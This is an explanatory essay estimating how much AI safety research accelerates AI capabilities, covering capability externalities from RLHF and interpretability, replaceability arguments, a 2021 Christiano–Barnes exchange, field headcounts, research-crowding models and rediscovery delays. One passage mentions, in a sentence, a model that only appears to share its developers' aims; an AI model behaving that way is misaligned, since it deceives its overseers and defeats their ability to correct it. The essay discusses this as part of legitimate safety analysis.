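# How much safety researchers speed up AI capabilities, given the size of the capabilities field

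## What the dispute is about

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Capabilities research is any work that makes AI systems more generally capable, whatever the motive. The two overlap because a method meant to make a system safer can also make it more useful or intelligent. A researcher who thinks powerful AI is dangerous may therefore end up helping to bring it about sooner.

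People have long disagreed about how much safety researchers speed up AI capabilities. One side holds that the effect hardly matters, because safety researchers are few, the capabilities field is vast, and others would soon have found the same things. The other side holds that safety researchers have had unusual ideas that the wider field would have been slow to find, so a head-count understates their influence. Both sides accept that there is some effect, but nobody can observe its size directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the safety researchers had done something else.

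### Safety work that adds capability

A capability externality is an increase in general AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. The term goes back to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which explains it with a graph. One axis shows a model's score on some safety measure, and the other shows its general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Starting from model A, a researcher might produce model B, which is safer but no more capable. If the researcher instead produces model C, which is both safer and more capable than model A, the added capability is the externality.

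Truthfulness is one of their examples. A more truthful model might be more accurate, better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), or more honest (it reports what it internally represents as true). Calibration and honesty are safety goals, but greater accuracy is a gain in capability, and a project on "truthfulness" can make a model considerably more accurate even if no one intended that.

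Three kinds of safety research come up repeatedly in the dispute. The most prominent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements to train a model. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. They usually give it some supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLHF a crucial tool for building the latest systems and describes the family of later training methods that grew up around it. The possible externality arises because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, users prefer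 smarter models, so training a model to please its users can amount to making it smarter.

Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a trained model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with merely observing a model's outputs, because it aims to find out what the model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Someone who knows why a model works may also see how to build a better one.

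Agent foundations is more abstract. It is theoretical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason and decide. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. One result is the logical inductor, a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Another is the Cartesian frame, a formal way of marking the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. This work is far from any commercial product, though a good theory of agents could in principle help someone build an agent.

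### Why anyone would mind

Someone who expects little danger from AI has no reason to worry about capability externalities and might welcome them. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call capabilities bad, but they argue that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind, so a more capable model may avoid some failures and do more damage in others.

The worry about speed also depends on the belief that safety research is behind and needs time to catch up. Barez and colleagues give a version of this view in their survey, writing that developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and that methods for explaining the results have lagged behind what the networks can do. They describe RLHF and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, as safety measures that work on behaviour. They warn that neither is robust against subtler failures,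 such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

If that is right, then what matters is how much good safety work gets done before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. The time remaining until AGI, or until some other stated level of AI power, is called the timeline. A capability externality could shorten the timeline, and each month lost is a month in which people could have worked on the problem. The harm in dispute is therefore naturally measured in days, weeks or months.

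### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or piece of work. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If this surgeon had gone into another profession, somebody else would probably have taken the post and performed many of those operations, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is likely to be fewer than 100 lives saved. Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the same work if this person had not.

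A safety researcher whose work speeds up AI can argue in defence that somebody else was about to do the same thing. The philosopher William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to other jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, he argues, the worker makes a difference of one life a week. He reasons the same way about harm. An engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company makes the climate worse only to the extent that she causes more emissions than the person who would otherwise have had the job.

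The defence is weaker than it first looks, and 80,000 Hours, which had popularised the replaceability argument, later admitted that it had sometimes presented it too simply. The argument establishes that a person's true impact is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller, so the remaining harm could still be large. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, or the best candidate may be far better than the second best. The person who would have taken the job also does something else instead, which has its own effects.

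All of this applies to research too. A laboratory may not pursue a line of work because it lacks the right person, and the person who had the idea may have been unusually well placed to have it. The knock-on effect also matters, because if a safety researcher solves a problem that a capabilities researcher would have solved next year, the capabilities researcher can spend that year on a different problem.

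An employer can fill a vacancy in weeks, but an idea that nobody has had may go undiscovered for years. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in 2020 that a capabilities team would otherwise have published in 2022. The safety team has made the method available two years earlier. Replaceability in research therefore depends largely on the rediscovery delay, the time until someone else would have found the same idea independently.

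### An exchange in 2021

The two positions appeared together in a few paragraphs of an online discussion in the spring of 2021. Paul Christiano had recently left OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. According to Filan (2021), he had joined OpenAI to work on alignment after a doctorate in learning theory, and had ended up running the language model alignment team. At the time of the discussion, he was setting up the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation.

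In *AMA*, a thread where Christiano took questions from readers, a reader asked him to suppose that in a hundred years it is clear his research was bad for the long-term future, and to say what happened. He offered several possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that he crowds out other people who would have done a better job on alignment. The last was that what he calls alignment significantly hastens the arrival of catastrophically risky AI. That could happen because developers need the techniques to build any AI with a big effect on the world, or because the promise of a controllable system encourages them to build and deploy more.

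He did not think it likely. He wrote that people who worry about such side effects often make "a huge quantitative error", because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of deliberate effort. Daniel Filan objected in the same thread that AI was a special case, because building intelligent machines to do useful tasks is just what a well-meaning person might try, and it had a serious chance of turning out very badly.

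Christiano replied that even if he worked full-time on pushing the field forward, he would be a small part of that effort, and that he was not trying to push it forward. He said he was a much larger part of the work that people would regret not having done if AI came sooner.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that his research shortens the remaining time by 0.1%. Everyone working on safety then loses about 0.1% of their time, and perhaps 0.1% of what they would have achieved. If he personally supplies 1% of that achievement, he adds ten times as much as his speedup takes away. The numbers could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion, as long as his share of the useful safety work stays well above his effect on the speed of the field. He said he was comfortable with the trade unless alignment work was not really helping, in which case he had more important reasons to give it up.

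Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, responded to the point about being a small part of the effort. Barnes wrote that if safety researchers are broadly correct about AI safety, they are right about some important things in AI development on which the rest of the machine-learning community is surprisingly wrong. They might therefore contribute "as much as a much larger fraction of the field". Barnes added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers, though the overall point still stood.

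So Barnes was disputing an important premise, but not the conclusion, or at least not yet. If the safety researchers are wrong about the danger, speeding up AI does little harm and the question matters much less. The case worth estimating is therefore the one in which they are right. In that case they have seen something that most experts missed, and it would be odd to assume that people with such foresight contribute exactly as much per head as everyone else.

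Still, someone can be right about a technology's dangers without knowing how to improve it. Asked in the same thread for the most important thing that alignment researchers had learned in ten years, Christiano suggested the argument that a trained system may be "trying" to do something, and may perform well in training regardless of what that something is. This is a reason for caution, but it is hard to see how a company would use it to improve a product. Asked which work he was proudest of, he named two candidates, one of which was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. In that case, the insight was also useful. Whether Barnes is right may therefore depend on which ideas one considers, and on how long others would have taken to find each one.

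### Four quantities

Any estimate of the speed-up depends on the values of four quantities, whether those values are stated or assumed. The following sections discuss each quantity and test it on historical cases.

The share of research is the fraction of all capabilities work that safety researchers do, including side effects. Christiano's "small part" is a claim about this fraction. Measuring it in people, money or computing power may give different answers.

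The speed added per share is how much each percentage point of research speeds up progress. The simplest assumption is that one per cent more research adds one per cent more speed. Crowding lowers the figure, because each additional researcher working at the same time adds less than the one before. Barnes's argument raises it for safety researchers, since it implies that each of them may speed up progress as much as several ordinary members of the field.

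The rediscovery delay matters most for single large ideas. When Barnes and Christiano disagreed about how obvious things were to other researchers, they were in effect disagreeing about how long this delay would be.

The last question is how much an idea's early arrival shortens the time to AGI. An idea that arrives two years early can bring AGI at most two years closer, because a field that gets the idea two years later makes two years of other progress in the meantime. It brings AGI the full two years closer only if everything else AGI needed was already in place, and the true figure could be far smaller. Christiano thought it more likely than not that even well-known technical advances, such as the simpler response rule for artificial neurons that made deep networks easier to train, are best seen as multipliers on hardware progress. On that view, the basic approach would eventually reach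 human-level competence without any particular one of them.

Two people can agree on some of these quantities and still reach very different conclusions, as happened in the comments under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, had brought about 10 billion dollars of additional investment in AI. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. But Habryka was counting total AI investment at 200 to 500 billion dollars for the year, so his guess meant an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that such an increase would shorten AI timelines by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the total effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

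Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Much of the gap came from how much each dollar speeds up progress. Habryka thought that this money would aim at AGI more directly than most AI investment, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and wanted to ask how many dollars had been moved forward in time, and by how much, which is the rediscovery delay applied to money. All of these figures were guesses. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, including Google and Microsoft, and so made AI harder to regulate, an effect that an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

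## The safety community's share of research, and how much speed it adds

### Counting safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is an online list of organisations that estimates how many full-time staff each devotes to safety. Its author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. In September 2025 it listed about 620 people doing technical research at 68 active organisations, and another 489 people working on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure is the relevant one here because policy work does little to make AI more capable. The same author had counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022.

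The total is inexact, partly because the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. More importantly, it covers only organisations that its author recognised as working on safety. A university researcher in technical safety commented that many people do safety work without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and suggested looking for more of them in Chinese research institutes. The author agreed that the list measures employment at AI safety organisations, which is only a proxy for the size of the field.

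The entries for the big companies are 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. These are an outsider's guesses and may be much too low. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, attributes to 80,000 Hours a broader estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big companies and in universities. That figure probably also includes many people who do no technical research.

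### Counting everyone else

Companies seldom publish how many of their employees do research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees in total on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *AI Lab Job Postings*, an analysis of vacancies by the research group Epoch AI, found that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database gives the staff of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, but for OpenAI it gives the whole company, including support staff whose counterparts at Google may work in other divisions.

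Estimates of the safety share at Anthropic vary widely with the assumptions used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic kept up that pace for another year, it had roughly 1,800 to 2,650 employees in September 2025, when the list included 40 safety researchers there. That is about 2% of the staff. If only a third of the staff did research, safety researchers made up between 4.5% and 7% of that group. If the list also missed two-thirds of Anthropic's safety researchers, the share rises to between 14% and 20%. Both adjustments are guesses, but an outsider has no good way to rule them out.

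The number of AI researchers worldwide is even less certain, because it depends on whether one includes people such as an engineer who adapts existing models for a bank. The table below assumes 100,000 researchers worldwide and 5,000 research staff at the leading companies, and uses 3,000 for "several thousand". All three are round figures for illustration.

| Safety researchers | Whole field, including them | Safety share |
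|---|---|---|
| 620 at listed organisations | 100,000 worldwide | 0.6% |
| 3,000 on the wider count | 100,000 worldwide | 3% |
| 90 inside the leading companies | 5,000 research staff at those companies | 1.8% |
| 620 at listed organisations | 5,000 at the companies plus 530 safety researchers elsewhere | 11% |

The right row depends on who advances the best AI systems. A worldwide count includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model, so if a few companies make most of the important advances, 100,000 is far too large a base. But safety researchers outside those companies affect their models only when someone inside uses the work, so counting all 530 outside researchers as company staff probably overstates their share. A few per cent seems a fair guess for 2025, with 10% on the high side.

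The share was probably higher in the past. The list's author fitted a curve to the years since 2010, and it has the number of technical safety researchers growing by 21% a year, much more slowly than the companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Over three years that is a twelvefold increase, while the count of safety researchers only doubled. That implies there were about six times as many safety researchers per OpenAI employee in 2022 as in 2025. The safety ideas that critics most often blame for speeding up AI, especially RLHF, date from 2022 or earlier, so today's share is probably too low for judging that period.

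### From share to speed

If the speed of capabilities progress were proportional to the amount of research, and capabilities researchers outnumbered equally good safety researchers by more than ten to one, moving every safety researcher into capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. Christiano thought the true figure was much lower.

In early 2023, an online discussion took up whether safety researchers should avoid projects with capability externalities. He expected that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and didn't worry about externalities at all, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even 10% more people working on capabilities would probably speed up progress by only about 3%, because of crowding and because research needs computing power (compute) as well as people. In his view, safety researchers would add less than that because they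 are not trying to speed anything up. He called this a rough argument and said that people should look at the facts in each case.

Christiano did not explain how he arrived at these numbers, but the following reconstruction comes close to both. Let L be the number of researchers, and suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and compute is held fixed. Adding 10% more researchers would then speed up progress by 10% if λ were 1 and not at all if λ were 0. Setting λ to 0.3 gives a speedup of about 2.9% (1.1^0.3 ≈ 1.029), which is close to Christiano's 3%.

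To estimate the other number, suppose 90 people work on capabilities and 10 on safety. The 90 include people who care about safety but spend their time building larger models or founding AI companies. If each safety researcher, through side effects alone, contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, the 10 together contribute as much as 2 capabilities researchers. The field then moves as fast as if it had 92 capabilities researchers instead of 90. Since (92/90)^0.3 ≈ 1.007, the safety researchers speed up progress by about 0.7%, which adds about 2.4 days of progress per year.

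The exponent λ and the contribution of one fifth per safety researcher are both guesses, so the next table gives the speed-up from 10 safety researchers in a field of 100 for different values of both.

| λ | One fifth of a capabilities researcher | One half | Equal | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 18.8% |
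| 1.0 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

With λ at 0.3, the speed-up stays below Christiano's 1% as long as a safety researcher contributes less than about 30% as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher. The speed-up shrinks almost in proportion to the safety share. If safety researchers make up 1% of the field instead of 10%, and each contributes a fifth as much as a capabilities researcher, they speed up the field by about five hours a year. The right-hand column shows how large the effect could be under Beth Barnes's 2021 argument. If each safety researcher contributes as much as three ordinary capabilities researchers, the speed-up is 9%, or about 33 days a year, even with strong crowding.

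A fifth may be too low for some kinds of safety research. In the same discussion, Christiano argued that companies hesitate to deploy AI systems that fail unpredictably or confidently make false statements. Work on honesty and on robustness (getting a system to behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs) can therefore have a lot of commercial value. He was wary of calling everything that makes AI more valuable in the short term "capabilities", since a better product does not necessarily bring AGI closer. The fifth also has to cover very different projects, and it is surely too high for most theoretical work on agents.

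### Crowding

Economists have long used an exponent like λ. In Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, the rate at which technology improves depends on how much research people are doing and on how advanced the technology already is. Tadepalli applies the model to AI with the equation

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. When many people work at the same time, some run the same experiments or pursue the same idea, so doubling the effort less than doubles the results. The other exponent, β, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

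Research becomes less productive when a field is crowded, because effort is wasted, and when easy ideas run out, which would slow progress even with a handful of researchers. The best-known evidence concerns the second effect. Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and Cunningham and colleagues draw on that work to say that steady progress in such industries takes ever more research. That finding alone does not establish how much an extra 10% of researchers would add this year.

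What researchers have estimated for AI is a combination of the two exponents. The technology level A has no natural unit, so, as Tadepalli explains, data on past progress can pin down the ratio of λ to β but neither of them separately. This ratio is the number of times that the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and the published estimates he collects are similarly spread out:

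- Erdil and colleagues (2024) put it at 0.83, using the history of computer chess.
- Davidson and Houlden (2025) put it at 1.2, using computer vision.
- Ho and Whitfill (2025) put it at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.
- Eth and Davidson (2025) give a range from 1 to 4.

Each of these estimates is compatible with Christiano's numbers and with much larger ones. For the language model estimate of 1.89, β must be about 0.16 if λ is 0.3, or about 0.53 if there is no crowding and λ is 1. Both pairs fit the same history, but 10% more researchers would speed up progress by 3% with the first pair and 10% with the second. The reconstruction uses 0.3 because that value reproduces Christiano's guess, and no measurement supports it.

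In a fast-growing field, however, the exponent matters less than one might expect. Suppose two versions of the AI field were identical except that one always had 10% more researchers. Tadepalli takes research staff to be growing almost 2.4-fold a year. At that rate a field grows by 10% in about 40 days, so the smaller field would reach any given size about 40 days after the larger one. Under Jones's equation, its technology would eventually fall about 40 days behind too, and never more than that.

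The exponent λ only determines how quickly the gap opens. When λ is 0.3, the larger field gains about ten days in the first year and less in each later year, because it has already found some of the ideas that the smaller field has yet to find. For 10 safety researchers who each contribute a fifth, working alongside 90 capabilities researchers, the gap levels off at about nine days. Multiplying the reconstruction's 2.4 days a year by twenty years would therefore overstate the gap.

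This result depends on the field continuing to grow very fast. If the field grew by 20% a year, 10% more researchers would eventually put it about six months ahead. The calculation also treats research effort as a single quantity, whereas AI research needs compute as well as people.

### The need for compute

Christiano's other reason for a low figure was compute. Researchers usually have to test their ideas for better training methods, and a company has a limited number of chips. If new staff have to share the same chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

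A rough calculation from costs gives a figure close to Christiano's 3%. Cunningham and colleagues show that research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. They also cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If that share holds for research as a whole, hiring 10% more researchers without buying more chips raises research effort by a third of 10%, or about 3.3%. The cost of compute alone can therefore account for Christiano's figure, without any crowding. Moderate crowding, with an exponent of 0.6 on total effort, would lower the result to about 1.9%.

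The calculation assumes that companies split their spending between people and chips so that a dollar spent on either buys about the same amount of progress. It also relies on an old cost share. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) projected that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for that year would exceed 15 billion dollars. If compute's share of the budget has grown, an extra researcher now adds proportionally less than the one-third figure implies.

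Companies short of chips might compensate by having researchers plan experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate from the results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace compute, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can readily replace compute with researchers. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and at zero the company needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

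Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute directly, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and staff can substitute for each other. But as the best models grow, realistic experiments have to grow too, so each one costs more even though chips are cheaper. When they allowed for this by counting how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, the elasticity was about zero.

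Either result could be wrong. The study has 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and its staff counts mix researchers with operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. The 90% figure for OpenAI implies nine times as much for research as for training final models, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

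This uncertainty makes fairly little difference to the question of safety researchers' influence. Whitfill and Wu asked what would happen if AI supplied an enormous amount of research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, and the answer to that depends heavily on the elasticity. Adding 10% more researchers is a much smaller change. If researchers again account for a third of the cost, and the company started with a sensible balance of people and chips, the extra researchers add 3.3% to research effort at an elasticity of 2.58 and still add 2.4% at 0.1. At exactly zero they add nothing, because there are no chips for them to use.

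The kind of research matters more. *Takeoff Speeds Presentation at Anthropic*, a talk about how fast AI might improve itself, points out that many improvements made after a model's main training don't need large experiments and mainly require clever people to think of new ways to get more out of existing systems. Much safety research happens at this stage, when developers shape how a trained language model behaves. So compute may limit a safety researcher less than a colleague who works on the main training run, and the average exponent may be too low for the safety researcher.

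Head-counts are also becoming a worse measure of research labour, because a researcher with a large budget for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) can do the work of several people. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents was doubling roughly every month. If companies give most of the agents to capabilities teams, safety researchers' share of research labour falls even while their share of the staff stays the same.

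### Exceptional researchers

All of these estimates treat researchers as roughly interchangeable. Whitfill and Wu list this among their study's simplifying assumptions. Tadepalli objects to it in the standard economic model, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research effort is just a quantity, then enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds that implausible, which seems right, because a large group can't replace Radford if nobody in it would have thought of training a large model to predict text.

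Scientific output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred people who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. If nobody wrote more than a hundred papers, the most productive tenth of authors would write more than half of all papers under this rule. Paper counts are a crude measure, and because a few papers matter far more than the rest, useful ideas could be even more unequally distributed.

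To see how this can affect the estimate, suppose the same field of 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers includes one person who can contribute as much as 100 ordinary researchers. As before, λ is 0.3, and anyone working on safety contributes a fifth of what they could have contributed by working on capabilities.

If the exceptional researcher works on capabilities, that group has 89 ordinary members and one worth 100, for a total of 189. The 10 safety researchers add 2 to that total. They speed up progress by 0.3%, or about a day a year, which is less than half the earlier estimate.

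If the exceptional researcher works on safety, the 90 capabilities researchers contribute 90, the nine ordinary safety researchers add 1.8, and the exceptional one adds 20, for a total of 111.8. The speed-up is (111.8/90)^0.3 ≈ 1.067, or 6.7%. That is more than 24 days a year and ten times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from one person. If this person's safety project happened to be as useful for capabilities as anything else they could have done, the speed-up would be about 25%, or three months a year.

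How worried one should be depends on where exceptional people work. If they are spread at random, there is a 10% chance that this one works on safety, and the expected speed-up is just under 1%. Christiano's figure would then be about right as an average, but the true effect would be larger if this person works on safety and smaller if they don't. The 10% chance that they work on safety would account for about 70% of the expected speed-up.

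Anyone arguing for a much larger average therefore needs a reason to think that safety research attracts more than its share of exceptional people. Barnes's argument about foresight is one such reason. But the capabilities field is much bigger and offers talented people great rewards, so it should have more of them in total.

Christiano doubted that the field was held back by a lack of unusual ideas. In the 2023 discussion, he wrote that safety and capabilities researchers both have plenty of them, and that most make no difference to progress. He thought the field had persistently overvalued cleverness and undervalued simply paying for larger models. If he was right, a brilliant safety researcher would do less for capabilities than the worked case suggests. Radford's example can't show whether he was, because Radford had both an unusual idea and an employer willing to pay for the computing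 power to scale it up. Someone equally gifted without those resources might have had little effect.

The crowding exponent may also be wrong for exceptional people. An exponent of 0.3 discounts an extra researcher heavily, partly because ordinary researchers duplicate one another's work, but someone pursuing an idea nobody else has had duplicates nothing. If compute isn't a constraint, the exceptional safety researcher and the nine ordinary ones would speed up progress by 24% without the discount, compared with 6.7% with it. Whether the discount should apply depends on how soon somebody else would have had the same idea.

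## How long an idea would have waited for another discoverer

A field of 100,000 researchers may include only five who are working on a particular question. If a safety researcher answers that question first, the rediscovery delay depends mainly on how many other people were working on it and how likely each was to succeed, and very little on the size of the field.

### A simple model of the delay

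Let n be the number of people looking for an idea, and p the chance that any one of them finds it in a given year. If they search independently and the chances stay constant, discoveries come at a rate of about np a year, so the expected wait for the first one is

delay ≈ 1/(np)

If 100 people each have a 2% chance per year of finding the idea, the rate is two discoveries a year and the expected delay is six months. With five such people, the rate is 0.1 a year and the expected delay is ten years. The field could be the same size in both cases.

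Ten years is the average wait, and the actual wait could be much shorter or longer. At a rate of 0.1 discoveries a year, there is about a 10% chance that someone finds the idea in the first year, a 37% chance that nobody finds it within ten years, and a 14% chance that nobody finds it within twenty.

Uncertainty about n, the number of people looking, makes the expected delay longer. If 100 people and five people are equally likely, the expected delay is the average of six months and ten years, or about five years and three months. Calculating the delay from the average number of people, 52.5, would wrongly give less than a year. Even a modest chance that hardly anyone was looking can therefore account for most of the expected delay.

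Growth in the field shortens the delay. If the five people looking for an idea multiplied 2.4-fold a year, like Tadepalli's research staff, the expected wait would fall from ten years to a little over two. But newcomers may all go to the popular topics, leaving just five people looking for this idea however large the field becomes.

In terms of this model, Beth Barnes's argument about foresight suggests that safety researchers tend to look where n is small. In a small enough niche, one person can be a large part of n. *Novelty Requires Explanation* (MacIver 2018) gives the example of test-case reduction, which means taking an input that makes a program fail and finding a smaller one that also does. MacIver guessed that he might have put in 1 to 5% of all the hours ever spent on it, so he was not very surprised to have found something new.

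### How often two people find the same thing

Nobody can observe n or p directly, but cases of multiple discovery give some idea of their product. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. According to Stein, the sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 cases by 1961. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Merton also noticed that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

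Merton thought multiples were the normal case. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises his view that a discovery with a single author is one that others would have made if that author had not made it first. As evidence, Merton pointed to how much scientists worry about priority, which would make little sense if they had no rivals. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a similar conclusion about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), which reviews the histories of famous inventions and argues that nearly all of them came from two or more teams working independently at about the same time.

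The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed from the late 1970s that chance could produce lists of multiple discoveries like Merton's even if no discovery was inevitable. In his models, many people try for many ideas, each with a small chance of success, and the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the ratio of triple to double discoveries should be μ/3. Merton's list had 179 doubles and 51 triples, which gives a μ of about 0.85. At that average, 43% of the ideas within reach would have had no discoverer, 36% would have had one, and 21% would have had two or more. Hundreds of multiples could therefore occur even if most available ideas had one discoverer or none. The calculation assumes that the list is representative, though, and historians are probably more likely to notice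 a discovery with five claimants than one with two.

A list of ideas that several people found independently cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out every idea that only one person found. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a whole population instead. In one, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences in 1966. Of these, 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, meaning that someone else had published their result first, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates that the chance of being scooped was about 2.5% per project, assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects.

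Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, leave unusually good records. They usually have to submit each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Losing teams therefore appear in the records even if they never publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used those records to find teams that had been racing to solve the same structure. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017, and Clancy, citing an earlier version of the work, reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

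Other methods give rates both above and below this. Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers kept using. In 5.6% of cases, two or more papers had introduced the same word in the same year, though some of those papers shared an author. Bikard searched the medical literature for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together, as if for a single finding, and found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers. His method only detects papers with enough citations, so it gives examples of multiple discovery but no reliable rate. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 official decisions on which of two US patent applicants had invented something first. Clancy calculates that even if all of these were true multiple discoveries, they would amount to about 0.02% of successful applications.

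If a project takes a year, a 2 to 3% chance of being scooped corresponds to an np of 0.02 to 0.03 and an expected delay of 33 to 50 years. Clancy calculates that this implies a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else would publish the idea within twenty years. So for an ordinary paper, there was probably nobody else about to write it.

Important ideas would usually have a shorter wait, because more people look for them. Clancy reports that the most popular group of related proteins in the data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that protein structures with more obvious potential attracted more competition and that teams finished them faster. If the yearly chance of being scooped is 10%, the chance that nobody else finds the idea within twenty years falls to 12%. At fifty times the ordinary rate of 2.5% a year, the expected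 delay would be under ten months.

However, many people will work on an idea only if they can see that it is promising. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand. A safety team that solves a problem every company is working on has probably saved the field a few months, but if it finds something valuable where nobody else thought it worth looking, the field could otherwise have waited many years for it.

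These calculations also assume that the chance of rediscovery stays the same after the first person gives up. Wars partly test this assumption because they stop news of discoveries from travelling. After 1914, scientists' citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared paper titles and found that the two sides' research topics became less similar each year. Frequent rediscovery should have kept the topics more similar, although each side may also have turned to its own wartime problems.

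The Cold War separated Soviet and Western mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became widely available, the total number of mathematics papers and citations changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have already found them.

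### What counts as the same discovery

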